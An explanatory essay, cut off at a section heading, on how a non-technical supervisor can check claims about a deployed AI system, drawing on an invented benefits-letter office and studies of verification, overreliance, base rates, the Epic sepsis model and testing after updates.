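# What a Non-Technical Supervisor of a Deployed AI System Can Verify

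## The supervisor's position and the kinds of claim that can be checked

A non-technical supervisor of an AI system is a manager who is responsible for how an organisation uses the system but has no training in machine learning, in which computers learn patterns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Hospitals, courts, insurers and government departments all have such supervisors. Often they ran the work before the software took over part of it, such as drafting letters, summarising files or scoring risks. Staff, vendors and members of the public make claims about the system, and the supervisor has to decide which ones to believe. The supervisor can check some of these claims in five minutes, but there are others that nobody can check.

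### The letter office

Suppose an AI system in a benefits office drafts 2,000 decision letters a month. Each letter tells a claimant whether the office will pay, how much, and why. A caseworker is supposed to compare each draft with the claimant's file before approving, editing or rejecting it. The office bought the system from a vendor, which runs it on its own computers and updates it every few weeks.

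The office is invented, but it closely resembles real ones. In April 2026 the British Home Office, which decides asylum claims, introduced a tool that turns the transcript of an asylum interview into the summary its decision makers read. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) describes the documents about the tool that the campaign group Open Rights Group obtained. The US Department of Veterans Affairs uses claims-processing technology alongside human processors, and its officials say AI will not replace those workers, according to *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say* (Robles, 2026).

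Everyone involved with the letter system sees a different part of it. The supervisor sees finished letters, complaints, case files on request, and whatever monthly report the vendor chooses to send. The caseworkers, who review individual cases, see one file at a time in detail and seldom learn what became of it. Technical staff can open the settings, records and test results, but many of them could not tell a correct benefit decision from a wrong one. Only the vendor knows what it changed in the last update. The claimant sees a single letter, but she knows more about her own income than anyone else does.

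*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) uses the EU AI Act's terms for the two organisations. The vendor is the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the office is the deployer, which uses it under its own authority. The paper also distinguishes two positions that a person can hold towards a system's decisions. The caseworker's approval is a "gate", since no letter leaves without it. A supervisor who reads the week's letters on Friday holds the other position, and can change how next week's letters turn out but not this week's, which have already been sent.

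An output is whatever the system produces for one case, such as a draft letter refusing housing support. A log is the automatic record of what the system received, produced and did, and when. One entry might show that the system received file 1182 at 10:42, produced a draft a minute later, and registered a caseworker's approval forty seconds after that. A failure report is any account that something went wrong, from any source. A claimant who phones to complain that her letter counts wages from a job she left in January has made a failure report, whether or not anybody writes it down. An override is when a caseworker strikes out the system's refusal and writes an award in its place.

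Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output despite available evidence against it. For example, the caseworker approves a draft that gives £1,240 even though the payslip open on her screen is for £940. Drift is a change in a system's accuracy over time caused by changes in the cases, the data or the software. The letters might be fine in spring, but in October the office begins to receive claims from self-employed drivers, whose earnings vary from week to week. Errors then increase even though nobody has changed the system.

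### Four classes of claim

In an ordinary month, a caseworker complains that a letter misstated a man's income, the vendor's account manager promises that errors are rare, and someone in IT assures the supervisor that the log records everything. Claims like these fall into four classes, according to what it would take to settle them.

| What settles the claim | Two examples from the letter office |
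|---|---|
| Reading one case | "This letter states the right income." "This letter gives the correct last date for an appeal." |
| Counting many cases | "Few letters are wrong." "Letters to self-employed claimants are wrong no more often than other letters." |
| Technical access | "The log is complete." "The version now running is the one the office tested in January." |
| No reliable method yet | "The stated reasoning is what drove the output." "No untried combination of circumstances will make the system draft a badly wrong letter." |

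Checking a claim about one letter requires the letter, the file and somebody who can read both. The result applies only to that letter, and even ten correct letters are very weak evidence that few letters are wrong. If 2% of the letters are wrong, which is 40 a month, a supervisor who picks ten at random and reads them with perfect care will find no errors about 82% of the time (0.98 to the power of ten).

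A single bad letter proves that a fault exists but not how common it is. Robles cites a member of Congress, Nikki Budzinski, who said some Department of Veterans Affairs employees report that the claims technology produces incorrect information. If the employees are right, the technology makes errors, but their reports don't show how many. The Home Office, by contrast, checked 203 summaries, and Illingworth writes that 45 of them (22%) failed. That figure is much more useful to a manager, although its meaning depends on how the department chose the summaries and what it counted as a failure, and the department did not publish the marking form.

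Some claims are about how the system runs and can't be checked by reading the letters alone. A supervisor can disprove the claim that the log is complete fairly easily, by finding one posted letter with no entry. Proving it takes somebody who knows every route by which the system can act and which of those routes write to the log. The supervisor also can't confirm the system's version from the caseworker's screen, because the number there is only a label the vendor supplied. Even a complete log doesn't settle much by itself. Manheim and Homewood (2025) point out in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that auditing logs for past errors works only if the auditing procedure can identify what happened.

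Nobody can yet reliably settle the remaining claims, with or without access. One is the claim that the reasons a system gives for a refusal are what produced it. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a prediction, and they note that methods which construct an explanation afterwards only approximate that process. Another is the claim about untried combinations, because tests cover only some of the circumstances a claimant can be in, and those circumstances keep changing. Manheim and Homewood go further and argue that designing controls to limit a system's failures becomes impossible if the context changes or the system's scope of action has no firm bounds.

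For a single letter, this uncertainty perhaps shouldn't trouble the supervisor much. Fok and Weld argue that in an isolated decision, faithfulness matters less than whether a person can check the answer. If the file and the rules support the refusal, it is right, even if the system reached it for a different reason. Faithfulness starts to matter when someone suspects that the system refuses people with foreign surnames and then writes up a respectable reason. No single explanation will expose that, but a comparison of many letters might, which would let the supervisor check part of the worry.

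### Independent evidence, and what it costs to consult

A supervisor can classify most claims by asking whether there is evidence independent of the system and how much time, effort or money it takes to consult. Independent evidence is evidence that the system neither wrote nor selected. A payslip can be independent evidence, but the system's summary of it is not, nor is the system's explanation of why the summary is correct.

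Fok and Weld addressed the first of these questions with a theory of why explanations from AI systems so rarely help people decide well. They proposed that an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets a person verify the recommendation. In one of their examples, an AI system answers "Ulm" when someone asks for Albert Einstein's birthplace, and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives it. The reader can verify the answer by reading that sentence. In another example, a system labels a film review "positive" and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. But the review goes on to call the film terrible, so a reader who looks only at the highlight will accept a wrong answer with more confidence than before.

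They then sorted 29 results from earlier experiments and checked whether people working with an AI system and its explanations did better than both the people alone and the system alone. The combination did better in all five cases where the explanation allowed verification. It did not in 21 of the other 24, and in the remaining three, people did as well with only the system's recommendation and confidence score. Because the people who proposed the theory sorted studies that were already finished, the result is better as a summary of the field than as a test of the theory.

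Knowing how a system works is different from being able to check what it produced. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) makes the same distinction, treating transparency as a property of the AI system and tying verifiability to a specific piece of advice. A vendor's two-hour presentation on the model's design may be honest and clear but still leave the supervisor unable to tell whether a letter the system wrote is right.

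Some checks can also confirm a claim but not refute it. Fok and Weld give the example of a maze. If the system draws a legal path to the exit, a path exists, but if it draws a path through a wall, a legal one may still exist. The same applies to case files. A payslip for £940 confirms the £940 in the letter, but a missing payslip does not show that the figure is wrong. Claims that something is the best of several options are harder still to check. Fok and Weld conjecture that if a maze had three exits and the question was which is nearest, one drawn path would be little help, and a reader would need the shortest path to each exit. So checking "this claimant qualifies for the payment" may take one look at the file, while checking "this is the most favourable payment she qualifies for" requires looking at every alternative.

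There is better experimental evidence on how the effort of checking affects reliance on AI. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI system suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted. For some participants, the system also highlighted its path. The highlighting made no detectable difference on small and medium mazes, since solving the maze was not much more work than checking the path. On large mazes (50 by 50 squares), it reduced overreliance. People overrelied more when the same path was given in words, such as "left, up, right", than when it was highlighted. Raising the bonus for a correct answer from one cent to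 fifty also made people more careful.

People in these studies reasonably chose to check when checking took little effort compared with the alternatives. In one condition, with only 15 participants, the path turned blue wherever it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer. But the researchers had drawn every explanation so that a wrong suggestion appeared as a path through a wall. A real system's explanations are not guaranteed to reveal its errors. The letter system may misread a payslip and attach the right page, or it may attach a wrong page that happens to agree with its mistake.

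*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) puts the bargain into a formula. Suppose a worker hands a task to an AI system that is right with probability p, and then checks the result with effort s, on a scale from 0 to 1. The expected cost of checking and correcting is

V(s) + (1 − p) × D(s) × W

where V(s) is the cost of that much checking, D(s) the chance that it catches an error if there is one, and W the cost of redoing the task by hand. The model assumes that light checking catches the obvious errors and that deeper checking takes recomputation, outside sources or an expert. One version sets V(s) = s + s²/2, so the first half of the effort costs 0.625 and the second half 0.875. In the letter office anyone can spot the wrong name at the top. The income takes a trip to the file, and whether a redundancy payment counts as income or as savings may take the most senior caseworker in the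 building. The formula has an awkward feature too. D(s) rises with effort, so a caseworker who looks harder also finds more letters to redo. She bears that cost herself, and most of the benefit goes to the claimant.

Later experiments address both questions and suggest that quick checking without independent evidence can be worse than slow checking with it. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 members of the public to judge facts that an AI system had supposedly extracted from science articles. The researchers had made 30% of the facts wrong. One group got the full article, another got three passages that a keyword search had picked from it, and the last got an AI-written explanation of the answer.

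| What people had to check against | Seconds per correct judgement | Share of answers accepted (70% were right) |
|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 71.5% |
| Three retrieved passages | 33.0 | 64.7% |
| AI-written explanation | 25.4 | 86.5% |

People who had the explanation checked answers fastest, but they caught fewer of the wrong answers than either of the other groups. They also trusted the system more. The prompt had told the model to justify the answer, which makes this a hard case, but not an unusual one among commercial products. For answers that drew on several parts of an article, the full text gave better accuracy than the explanation. A busy office might still choose explanations because they save time. If a letter contains ten facts and a caseworker takes as long over each as these volunteers did, checking 2,000 letters a month against full files would take about 254 hours,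 compared with 141 using explanations.

The placement of evidence also matters. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, put two source documents next to each AI verdict on a factual claim, one click away. Of 208 participants, 64% opened both documents every time; in earlier studies that gave links to outside pages, 10–28% of people clicked. Yet participants still went along with the system 36% of the time when it was wrong, so opening a document doesn't guarantee that a person will use it. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found that showing fact-checkers only search results and quoted evidence helped them on cases where the AI system was unsure, but adding the system's verdict and confidence led them to rely on it too much. The evidence alone also stopped helping once the fact-checkers had practice.

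*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that gave people the two most likely answers from GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, each with a short explanation, on questions where the model was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model's suggestion was correct, and by 5.3 points, too small a rise to distinguish from chance, where the suggestion was wrong. The difficulty of many of the questions may partly explain this, but the theory would predict a similar result, because two answers and two explanations from one model contain no independent evidence.

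The same reasoning applies to the caseworkers' 2,000 approvals a month, which may not be independent checks. Baum and Laux distinguish a person who forms a judgement independently of the system from one who forms it through the system. A caseworker who reads the draft first and glances at the file afterwards is closer to the latter, so the supervisor should not treat that approval as a second source. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a study of people who use AI chatbots, only 38% said they always verify the output, while 51% said they do so selectively and 11% said never. One participant checked more when an error would matter more, when they knew less about the subject, and when the answer seemed illogical. The first two rules are sensible, but the third would miss the letter with £1,240 in place of £940, because the wrong amount doesn't seem illogical.

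### Answers that come later, or never

All of this assumes that a right answer exists on the day of the check, as it does for the income in a letter. Many AI systems in public offices instead produce forecasts, for which the evidence does not yet exist. Suppose the vendor also offers the benefits office a score for how likely a claimant is to be back in work within six months. The office cannot tell whether the score is right on the day it appears, but it may know six months later if it keeps track of who returned to work. If it used the score to decide who got help finding a job, though, it will never learn how those people would have done without the help.

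Waiting for the outcome does not fully settle whether following the advice was right in a single case, either. Fok and Weld imagine two identical loan applications for which a system gives the same advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults. It would be odd to say that the bank was right to follow the advice once and wrong the other time, when nothing distinguished the applications. Their real example is reoffending. A criminal's age may correlate with the likelihood of a new offence, but chance and unseen circumstances also play a part, and no explanation removes them. They prefer to ask whether the system could be expected to do better than the person, given what anyone knew at the time.

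A supervisor can almost never judge a forecast about one person from that case alone. Judging it requires counting outcomes across many cases, which means waiting for them. A supervisor therefore learns very little from hearing "the score was wrong about Mr Hughes", whereas "the letter was wrong about Mr Hughes's income" is a finding, because one case can settle it. The supervisor can check the forecast's inputs at once, such as whether the score used the right date of birth.

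### Knowing the work and knowing the technology

A supervisor can use independent evidence only if they can understand it. In Fok and Weld's theory, a person can verify a recommendation only if they know enough about the task to recognise a correct solution. The research on group problem solving that they draw on requires only that members who could not find the answer themselves know enough to accept it when somebody shows them. The person needs to know about the task, but not about machine learning. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, make a similar division, with developers monitoring technical functions against benchmarks and domain experts judging outputs from their knowledge of the field.

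The most common kind of supervisor is probably a former caseworker who knows benefits and has never trained a model. She can check individual letters as well as anyone in the office. She can also define what counts as an error, which has to be done before anyone counts errors, and she will notice when a letter is misleading even though every figure in it is correct. She cannot establish that the log is complete, so she has to ask someone for proof.

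A manager who came from finance or procurement may know neither the work nor the technology. They can still check that the £940 in the letter matches the £940 on the payslip. But the match doesn't show whether the rules call for pay before or after tax, or for this month's pay or an average, and the manager may not know to ask. Beyond such matching, the manager can mostly arrange for others to judge the work and then count the results. For example, they can have two experienced caseworkers judge the same letters separately, without seeing the system's draft, and count how often the caseworkers disagree with the system and with each other.

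Reading more letters will not close this gap. Manheim and Homewood note that reviewers miss errors because they are fallible or because they lack the understanding to find that type of failure. Further review helps only with fallibility. If no one who checks the letters knows that the rule on redundancy pay changed in April, a fifth reader will pass the same wrong letter as the first four.

Occasionally an office has a manager with both kinds of knowledge, who can check a letter against the file and also question the vendor's test design. Such a manager is much harder to put off with an inadequate answer. But if the contract keeps the logs and version history with the vendor, even this manager has to ask for them, and still cannot tell what caused a particular refusal.

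## Testing the system before use and after each update

Vendors usually describe accuracy as a percentage. Suppose the benefits office's vendor also sells a tool that flags claims for fraud investigators, and advertises it as 90% accurate. That figure doesn't show how many investigators the office will need or how many honest claimants will get an alarming phone call, but the supervisor can estimate both with a little multiplication.

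### From a percentage to a count

The calculation takes three numbers. Two come from the vendor: sensitivity, the share of fraudulent claims that the tool flags, and specificity, the share of honest claims that it correctly leaves alone. The third is the base rate, the share of all claims that are fraudulent. The office has to supply that one, because it differs from place to place. If both of the vendor's figures are 90%, and 2% of 10,000 claims are fraudulent, the expected result is this:

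| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Honest claims | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| All claims | 1,160 | 8,840 | 10,000 |

The tool raises 1,160 flags, of which 180 (about 16%) are correct, so roughly five in six of the people it flags have done nothing wrong. The vendor's accuracy figure is still true, since the tool sorts 9,000 of the 10,000 claims correctly. But a tool that never flagged anyone would sort 9,800 correctly, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a tool detects fraud when fraud is rare.

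In general, if b is the base rate,

share of flags that are correct = (b × sensitivity) / (b × sensitivity + (1 − b) × (1 − specificity))

The same tool's flags would be correct half the time if 10% of claims were fraudulent, but only 4% of the time if 0.5% were. Specificity matters more here than sensitivity because honest claims far outnumber fraudulent ones. Raising specificity to 99% would cut the wrong flags from 980 to 98, and about 65% of flags would then be correct. Raising sensitivity to 99% instead would catch 18 more frauds, but only 17% of flags would be correct.

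A tool may be worth paying for even if 16% of the claims it flags are fraudulent, since investigators who picked claims at random would find fraud in only 2% of them. The base rate is usually a guess, because an office knows only about the frauds somebody discovered, so it makes sense to do the calculation with both a low guess and a high one. Once the tool is running, the supervisor can compare the number of flags with the forecast. If 2,500 arrive instead of 1,160, the vendor's figures or the office's guess must be wrong. Finding the 20 missed frauds among the 8,840 unflagged claims is much harder, and depends on how many of those claims the office can check.

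### Six questions about an accuracy figure

The arithmetic is only as accurate as the vendor's two percentages, which come from a test on a particular set of cases. The supervisor can ask six questions about that test and confirm part of each answer.

| Question | What the supervisor can confirm | What needs technical staff |
|---|---|---|
| Whose cases were they? | Whether the test report names the organisations, and whether their work resembles the office's | Whether the vendor also used the test cases to build the system |
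| How recent were they? | The dates, and which rules have changed since | Whether the version in the test is the one now running |
| Which groups did they include? | Whether there are separate figures for, say, self-employed claimants | Whether a difference between groups is larger than chance would produce |
| What threshold did the test use? | The setting in the office, and how many flags it produces each week | What sensitivity and specificity would be at another setting |
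| What counted as the right answer? | Whether the definition matches the office's rules, by reading some of the marked cases | Whether the data fed to the system already gave the answer away |
| Who did the testing? | Who ran it, who paid, and whether anyone outside the vendor has published results | Whether a rerun gives the same figures |

The threshold is the score at which a tool raises a flag. A lower threshold catches more true cases but raises more false alarms, so an accuracy figure for one threshold doesn't apply at another. The supervisor can also ask for what is listed in the last column by name. The contract and the law determine who must supply it.

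### The Epic Sepsis Model

All six questions came up with Epic Systems' sepsis model, which hundreds of American hospitals had installed before anyone outside the company tested it thoroughly. Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs and kills quickly if doctors miss it. Epic, which sells patient-record software, built the model to score each patient's risk every 15 minutes. According to Healthcare Innovation, Epic developed and validated it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. MedCity News (2021) reported that hospitals chose their own alert threshold.

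In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues checked the scores from Epic's model against the records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals in 2018 and 2019. They measured the area under the curve, which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without. Random scores would get 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

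The counts are easier for a manager to use. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. At the threshold the team examined, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). It caught the other 843, so about 12% of the stays with alerts involved sepsis.

Most of the dispute was about what counted as the right answer. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and dropped scores that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition was not the one that mattered to hospitals or patients. University of Michigan's *Widely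 used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports on a later study in which the model did no better than a coin toss when it had only the data from before patients received tests or treatment. A manager with no training in statistics could have asked whether the tool was detecting sepsis or detecting that doctors already suspected it.

Epic replied that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The Michigan team had cited the same 183 patients, 7% of those with sepsis, as evidence of how little the model added. The model raised about 38 alerts for each patient it caught who had not received antibiotics in time. Deciding whether catching these patients justifies that many alerts takes knowledge of the wards more than of statistics.

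Results also varied by place. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, in a study of nine hospitals, the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports areas under the curve from 0.47 to 0.83 across several outside tests.

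Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that it had begun work on a new version of its sepsis model in February 2021 and released it in August 2022 (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, 2022). Hospitals can tune this version on data from their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues followed it through 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, all of which had tuned it first (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). It beat the old version at every site, with an area under the curve between 0.82 and 0.92, much as Epic had reported.

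The new version still needs local testing. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the alert threshold at 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get far more alerts than it expected, or miss far more patients. Between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, depending on the hospital. Michigan's 13% was close to its 2021 figure, although the definition of sepsis had changed and the tool now caught 60% of cases there, up from 33%. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within 12 hours, but only four to eight if sepsis at any later point in the stay counted. The definition of sepsis included only patients who received antibiotics and had samples tested for infection, so it left out anyone whose sepsis nobody treated.

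More than 100 organisations still used the original model in August 2025, as Wong and colleagues note.

### How many hospitals test their own tools

National surveys suggest that most American hospitals that use predictive tools now test them on their own patients, but a large minority do not. Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed 2,425 hospitals' answers to a 2023 survey. According to a summary from the University of Minnesota, about 65% used predictive models, and 61% of those had evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias. The share of hospitals testing their models is rising. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports that in 2024, 70.7% of adopting hospitals checked all or most of their models for accuracy and 56.9% did so for bias. That year, 58.1% monitored models after putting them into use.

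Hospitals reported these figures about themselves, and a "yes" may mean anything from a year-long study to an afternoon spent looking at a spreadsheet. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* explains that the survey asked specifically about evaluation with the hospital's own data. But the question was about predictive tools such as sepsis scores, so the testing figures don't cover tools that write text, which are much more like the letter system. Those tools have spread faster since. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32% a year earlier, most often to write up consultations.

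### Cases with known answers

The sepsis studies needed research teams and thousands of records. A supervisor can run smaller tests of the letter system by entering cases on the same screen that caseworkers use, without posting any of the letters.

The most useful test is a fixed set of cases with known answers. The office might take 100 past claims, change the names, and have two experienced caseworkers agree on what each letter should say before anyone sees the system's draft. The set should include ordinary claims, awkward ones such as redundancy payments, and every case the system has already got wrong. It should also include a few files with a missing payslip, which the system ought to pass to a person. The office should not show the set to the vendor, who could adjust the system until it passed. The office should run all 100 cases before buying the system and again after every update.

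A higher total score can hide new errors. If the old version got 90 letters right and the new one gets 92, the new version may have corrected seven letters and made errors in five that were previously right, and all five may be to self-employed drivers. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) found such losses when newer language models judged whether documents were relevant to a search, even where the overall score rose. Moving from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to version 3.5 produced a loss rate of 4.8% with one set of instructions and 11.5% with another. Returning to the old version after a successful upgrade could cause even more losses, so the office should test a reversal too.

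*RADE* (2026) proposes comparing versions by the share of test cases whose outcome changes. If six of 100 claims change between award, refusal and referral, the figure is 6%. Some of those changes may be improvements, so the supervisor has to read the six files to judge them. The figure also misses changes within an outcome. If the old version awarded £940 and the new one awards £1,240, both count as awards, and only somebody who compares the amounts will notice the difference. *RADE* recommends adding a second set of fresh cases each time, because a fixed set gradually stops resembling the claims that arrive.

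Testing only when the vendor announces an update may miss other changes. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a small manual trial in which database code from Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model passed every test one day and failed one the next. The provider may have changed something without notice, or the model may just write slightly different code each time. Running each case several times helps to tell these apart, and running the whole set monthly catches unannounced changes. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no single warning sign that predicts, across models and tasks, which cases an update will make worse, so there is no good shortcut for choosing which ones to rerun.

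A pass shows that the system handled those 100 cases correctly that day. It doesn't give the error rate for real letters, because the office chose many of the cases for their difficulty. A failure proves that the system can get that kind of letter wrong. If the previous version got the same case right every time, the update is the likely cause, though the vendor will have to find out what in the update caused the failure.

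### The same case in different words

Claimants in the same circumstances should get the same decision, whether they write "I lost my job in January" or "my employer let me go on the 14th of January". To test this, the supervisor can take 20 of the known cases and write four versions of each, changing the order of the facts, the formality or the spelling, or adding an irrelevant sentence about the claimant's dog.

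The best evidence that testing is worth doing comes from Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*. They wrote 136 groups of four closely related questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and put each question to 18 AI models six times. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. But when a model had to answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, the same five succeeded on an average of 86% of the groups. Two models that were 6.6 percentage points apart on a single try were 29.4 points apart on this stricter measure.

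Some drop is inevitable when the standard is 16 correct answers in a row. If errors fell at random, a model that was right 97.8% of the time would get all 16 right in only about 70% of groups. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, had that accuracy but got all 16 right in 92.4% of groups, because its errors were concentrated in a few questions that it got wrong nearly every time. Asking one of the other questions repeatedly would not have exposed those errors. Among the 12 best models, most groups with any failure had only one faulty version out of four. In such a group, a tester who tried one version at random would have missed the fault three times in four.

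The 86% does not predict performance on benefit letters, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had answered incorrectly, and individual people working without tools got 90.8% of the original questions right. The kinds of error are more informative. Misreading an image accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with images than with text. If claimants send photographs of their payslips, the test set needs photographs too, including some that are crumpled or have a thumb over the corner. In 40% of the failures, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element, which a caseworker could easily overlook in a letter.

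If all the versions of a case produce the same decision, the changes in wording didn't affect it. The decision may still be wrong every time, which is why the cases need known answers. If the decisions differ, the supervisor should run each version several times unchanged. The cause is chance variation in the system if the same version gets different decisions, and the wording if each version gets the same decision every time. Both are faults, since a claimant's money shouldn't depend on either. A few clean runs prove little, because a fault that appears in 5% of runs has about an 81% chance of not appearing in four runs.

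### Pairs that differ in one detail

A supervisor who suspects that the system refuses people with foreign surnames can test it with pairs of files identical except for the name, such as Thomas Walker and Tariq Hussain. A consistent difference in the decisions must then come from the name. Real letters are harder to interpret, because claimants with different surnames may also differ in their earnings or kind of work.

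The difference has to be consistent across repeated runs. Suppose the system refuses a borderline claim in 20% of runs, whatever name is on it. If the supervisor runs each file once, the two decisions will disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8) by chance. So each file needs many runs, and the test needs several names on each side. If the gap is small, somebody with statistical training should judge whether it is real.

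A pass is weak evidence if the claim is so clear that any version of the system would pay it, because the name could not have changed the decision. Borderline files make a better test, but the result still covers only names. A postcode or a previous employer can also indicate where someone's family comes from, and each would need its own test pairs.

Some pairs should produce different decisions. If one claimant's savings are a pound below the legal limit and the other's are a pound above, identical letters mean the system has overlooked the difference or misapplied the rule. In 8% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues collected, the model ignored the detail that set the question apart, and either answered a familiar version of it or accepted a false premise.

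### What people without technical training find

There is fairly good evidence that people with no technical training can find faults in AI systems, including some that specialists miss. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) used case studies to argue that ordinary users notice harms that are hard to detect in formal audits, because they use the system in real situations and know what is normal there. *Investigating Youth AI Auditing* (2025) cites several studies in which users of image generators found biases that expert auditors had missed. *MonitrLLM* (2026) describes earlier work in which community members led large investigations once they had help forming hypotheses and collecting and presenting evidence.

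*WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of what such testers do. In the study, 45 university students looked for harmful outputs from Stable Diffusion, which makes pictures from written descriptions. Their screen showed the results of two descriptions side by side, along with worked examples from experts. Of the 164 reports they filed, 74% compared one description with another. One student saw nothing wrong with the pictures for "Pakistani people" until they appeared beside those for "Indian people", which were of clearly better quality. The study is the best direct support for paired tests, but it is limited. The students judged pictures instead of decisions, some were studying computer science, and no group worked without the screen, which encouraged comparison.

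The students also left large gaps. Of the labels they attached for affected groups, 37% were for race and 32% for gender, and no student examined, for instance, age together with income. Students who read more of the worked examples found problems at a higher rate, but often by submitting slight variations on the examples. Deng and colleagues also paid 84 people recruited online to review the reports, and these reviewers usually understood the complaint. In a few cases, the researchers understood the complaint but most reviewers did not. The researchers suspect that some of these reports came from students whose backgrounds few of the reviewers shared. A supervisor who settles such reports by majority vote may throw out those that only a minority of staff could have made.

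Knowing the subject doesn't guarantee a thorough test. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten subject experts tested a system that answers scholarly questions. They devised traps, including misleading questions, but only one set out to check whether the system's citations were correct. The others who found wrong citations did so by accident.

It is still useful for testers to try their own tasks. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) studied how people informally try out AI models on their own work. In several of its comparisons on programming tasks, the preferred model changed when personalised requests replaced the standard test questions. A caseworker who tries the letter system on last week's worst file may learn something that no vendor's benchmark covers. But she will probably test for the problems she already worries about. In the *WeAudit* study,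 12 of the 45 students said that seeing which topics others had covered led them to try neglected ones. The office can keep a shared list of claim types and claimant groups for the same purpose, and give each tester a part of it. It can also assign dull jobs, such as checking that every regulation a letter cites exists.

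## Checking a single output against the evidence

Tests on prepared cases show how the letter system handles claims the office chose. Once real letters are going out, caseworkers check each one against the claimant's file, and the supervisor does the same when a complaint comes in or a letter looks odd. AHRQ, the US government's healthcare quality research agency, calls clinicians in the same position the "final filter" for AI output. It adds that the arrangement relies on people reviewing effectively and consistently, which they don't always do.

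### Four steps for one letter

Suppose the system drafts a letter refusing Mrs Okafor help with her rent. The draft gives her monthly income as £1,240 and the limit as £1,100, cites a regulation, and sets a deadline for her appeal. A person can check whether the refusal is right in four steps.

The first step is to decide which documents the letter should be based on, before looking at which ones the system used. For this refusal, they are the payslip for the right month and the text of the regulation. Choosing them first helps the supervisor notice if the system has attached the wrong page.

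The next step is to check the facts that would change the decision. If Mrs Okafor earned £1,090, the office would have to pay, so somebody needs to check the income, the month it covers and the limit. A misspelt street name needs correcting, but it wouldn't affect the refusal. A letter with twenty facts may have only four or five that matter this much. The appeal date is one of them, because a wrong date could make her miss the chance to challenge the decision.

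The third step is to look for what the letter leaves out, by reading through the file and checking it against the letter. Every line of the draft may be accurate and the refusal still wrong, because the file contains a note, not mentioned in the letter, that Mrs Okafor lost her job on 14 January. Checking the letter line by line will never turn up that note. A short checklist for each type of letter helps, with items such as recent job changes, savings and other adults in the home.

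Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* describes a study in which Dartmouth College researchers used 146,000 real conversations to compare AI-written replies to patients with what doctors would write. The AI drafts often ran too long, skipped follow-up questions and included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details. Skipped questions are especially easy to overlook because nothing in the draft shows where they should have been.

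The person can then approve the letter, correct it, ask the claimant for a document, or pass the file to someone who knows more. "I can't tell" is a legitimate result. If the payslip is missing, nobody has verified the £1,240, and approving the letter would hide that. Noting which document settled each fact helps a second person repeat the check in a minute or two.

Checking and correcting a draft sometimes takes more time than the draft saved. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that doctors may spend longer editing AI-drafted replies than they would have spent writing them. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots edited nearly all AI drafts before sending them, and that the time savings were inconsistent. But an edit doesn't prove that anyone checked the draft, because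 a caseworker can tidy the second paragraph and leave the wrong income in the first.

### When the evidence takes expertise to read

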